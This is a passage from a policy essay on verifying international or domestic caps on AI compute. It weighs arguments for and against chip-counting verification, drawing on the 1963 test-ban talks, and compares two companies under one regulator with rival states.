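Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowing the simplest of their verification layers to set up, and they suggest narrow, private channels for it. Rewards and a safe way to leave the country might persuade more people to report violations, though they might also attract false claims. Whistleblower protections would help much less in a country where the government had ordered the violation.

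### The case against verification

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They say countries compete in computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and write, "None of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings." They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.

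They also expect unequal compliance, arguing that American courts would make American companies obey an agreement while China's leaders would ensure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and remote computing without seeking China's agreement.

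The objection about flexible models is a strong one against rules on use, but it has less force against a cap that only counts chips. Dodge and Hochberg call hardware the most visible part of the problem. Their policy would require much of the same chip tracing, because the United States can't deny China chips without knowing who buys them and where they go. Their evidence of leaks in the current controls is a fair warning, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate supports it. But those controls are one-sided, and under a two-sided cap China would have something to lose by cheating.

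Their prediction about cheating is harder to rebut. The Versailles case shows that governments can detect a violation and still do nothing, which better sensors wouldn't fix.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, makes a more measured case for caution. It begins with the 1963 negotiations on a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were judgments about how much doubt to accept, not technical measurements. If there had been 20 suspicious tremors a year and one was a bomb, three random inspections would have had a 15% chance of finding it, and seven a 35% chance. The governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

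Daley thinks AI could make such disputes worse because each improvement in monitoring can create a new fear. Better analysis of power and chip data helps inspectors detect a secret training run, but it also helps them work out when a laboratory runs experiments and how fast a country could mobilise its compute. The inspected country then restricts the data, which makes its rival less certain and leads it to ask for more access. Opponents of the agreement in both countries can cite the remaining doubt as proof that verification has failed.

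A ratio seems especially open to this kind of argument because both totals can be disputed. An American opponent could insist on the highest estimate of China's chips, and a Chinese opponent on the highest estimate of America's. With errors of 5% and 30%, they could use the same inspection report to reach opposite conclusions about whether A had broken a 2-to-1 cap.

Daley still thinks verification is worth pursuing. He wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether a party complied, and that let the inspected country see what the inspectors collected and kept. He also recommends that experts from both sides test the methods together before their governments take fixed positions. Seismologists did this for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but Daley warns that AI moves too quickly for a programme that long.

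The tests should measure the speed of detection as well as its accuracy, because once a developer has trained and copied a model, it is too late to prevent the violation. A cap on chips gives more warning than a limit on training runs, since building a large data centre takes longer than training a model in it. A country that could detect 50,000 undeclared chips within three months might accept more uncertainty than one that needed a year.

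Supporters of verification reply that technology can give negotiators more options. Harack and colleagues point to new ways of checking missiles near the end of the Cold War, which helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can expose secrets, slow useful research and concentrate power in whoever controls the monitoring. They would limit verification to very large amounts of compute and require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

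### Companies under one government, and rival states

If A and B are companies in the same country, ordinary regulation can handle most of the difficult questions. The government can demand invoices, cloud contracts and electricity bills, and can punish false statements. One auditor can examine both companies by the same method on the same day. If each total is accurate to within 2%, a measured ratio of 2 to 1 means the true ratio is between 1.92 and 2.08.

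The auditor can also keep both totals confidential and tell each company only whether it complies. A might still work out B's total from its own ceiling, but the rest of B's records would stay private.

| Question | Two companies under one government | Two rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the totals? | A regulator or a licensed auditor | A joint body, with each side's intelligence agencies checking its work |
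| Are sales records enough? | Nearly, together with cloud contracts and site visits | No, if either state has its own chip factories |
| Who trusts the monitoring devices? | Both companies can accept a device the regulator approves | Each state needs to inspect the device or supply its own |
| How does anyone notice a shift of effort? | Auditors with access to staff, payroll and data purchases | Mostly test results, intelligence and defectors, unless the states exchange auditors |
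| What happens if a party refuses access? | Fines or a court order | Diplomatic pressure, or an end to the agreement |

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly separates transparency, meaning a government's view into its own AI industry, from verification technology for parties that don't trust each other. Two companies could begin with transparency while researchers were still working on verification technology.

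A domestic system has its own weaknesses. The government may depend on both companies for military AI and hesitate to punish either. Companies would need permission from host countries for inspections of their data centres abroad. Small firms could face heavy reporting costs unless the rules exempted them.

Rival states could tolerate less precise counts if they chose a looser ratio. They could start by exchanging chip totals and allowing a few inspections, then add more intrusive checks as the equipment improved. That would leave room for cheating in the early years, when the counts were least accurate, but it would let each side correct honest mistakes before either side lost many chips because of them.

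A cap between an American company and a Chinese one would need almost everything a treaty between their governments would need. Even if both companies were willing to share their records, either government could hold chips on its company's behalf, forbid auditors to visit, or classify the research the other company most wanted to see.
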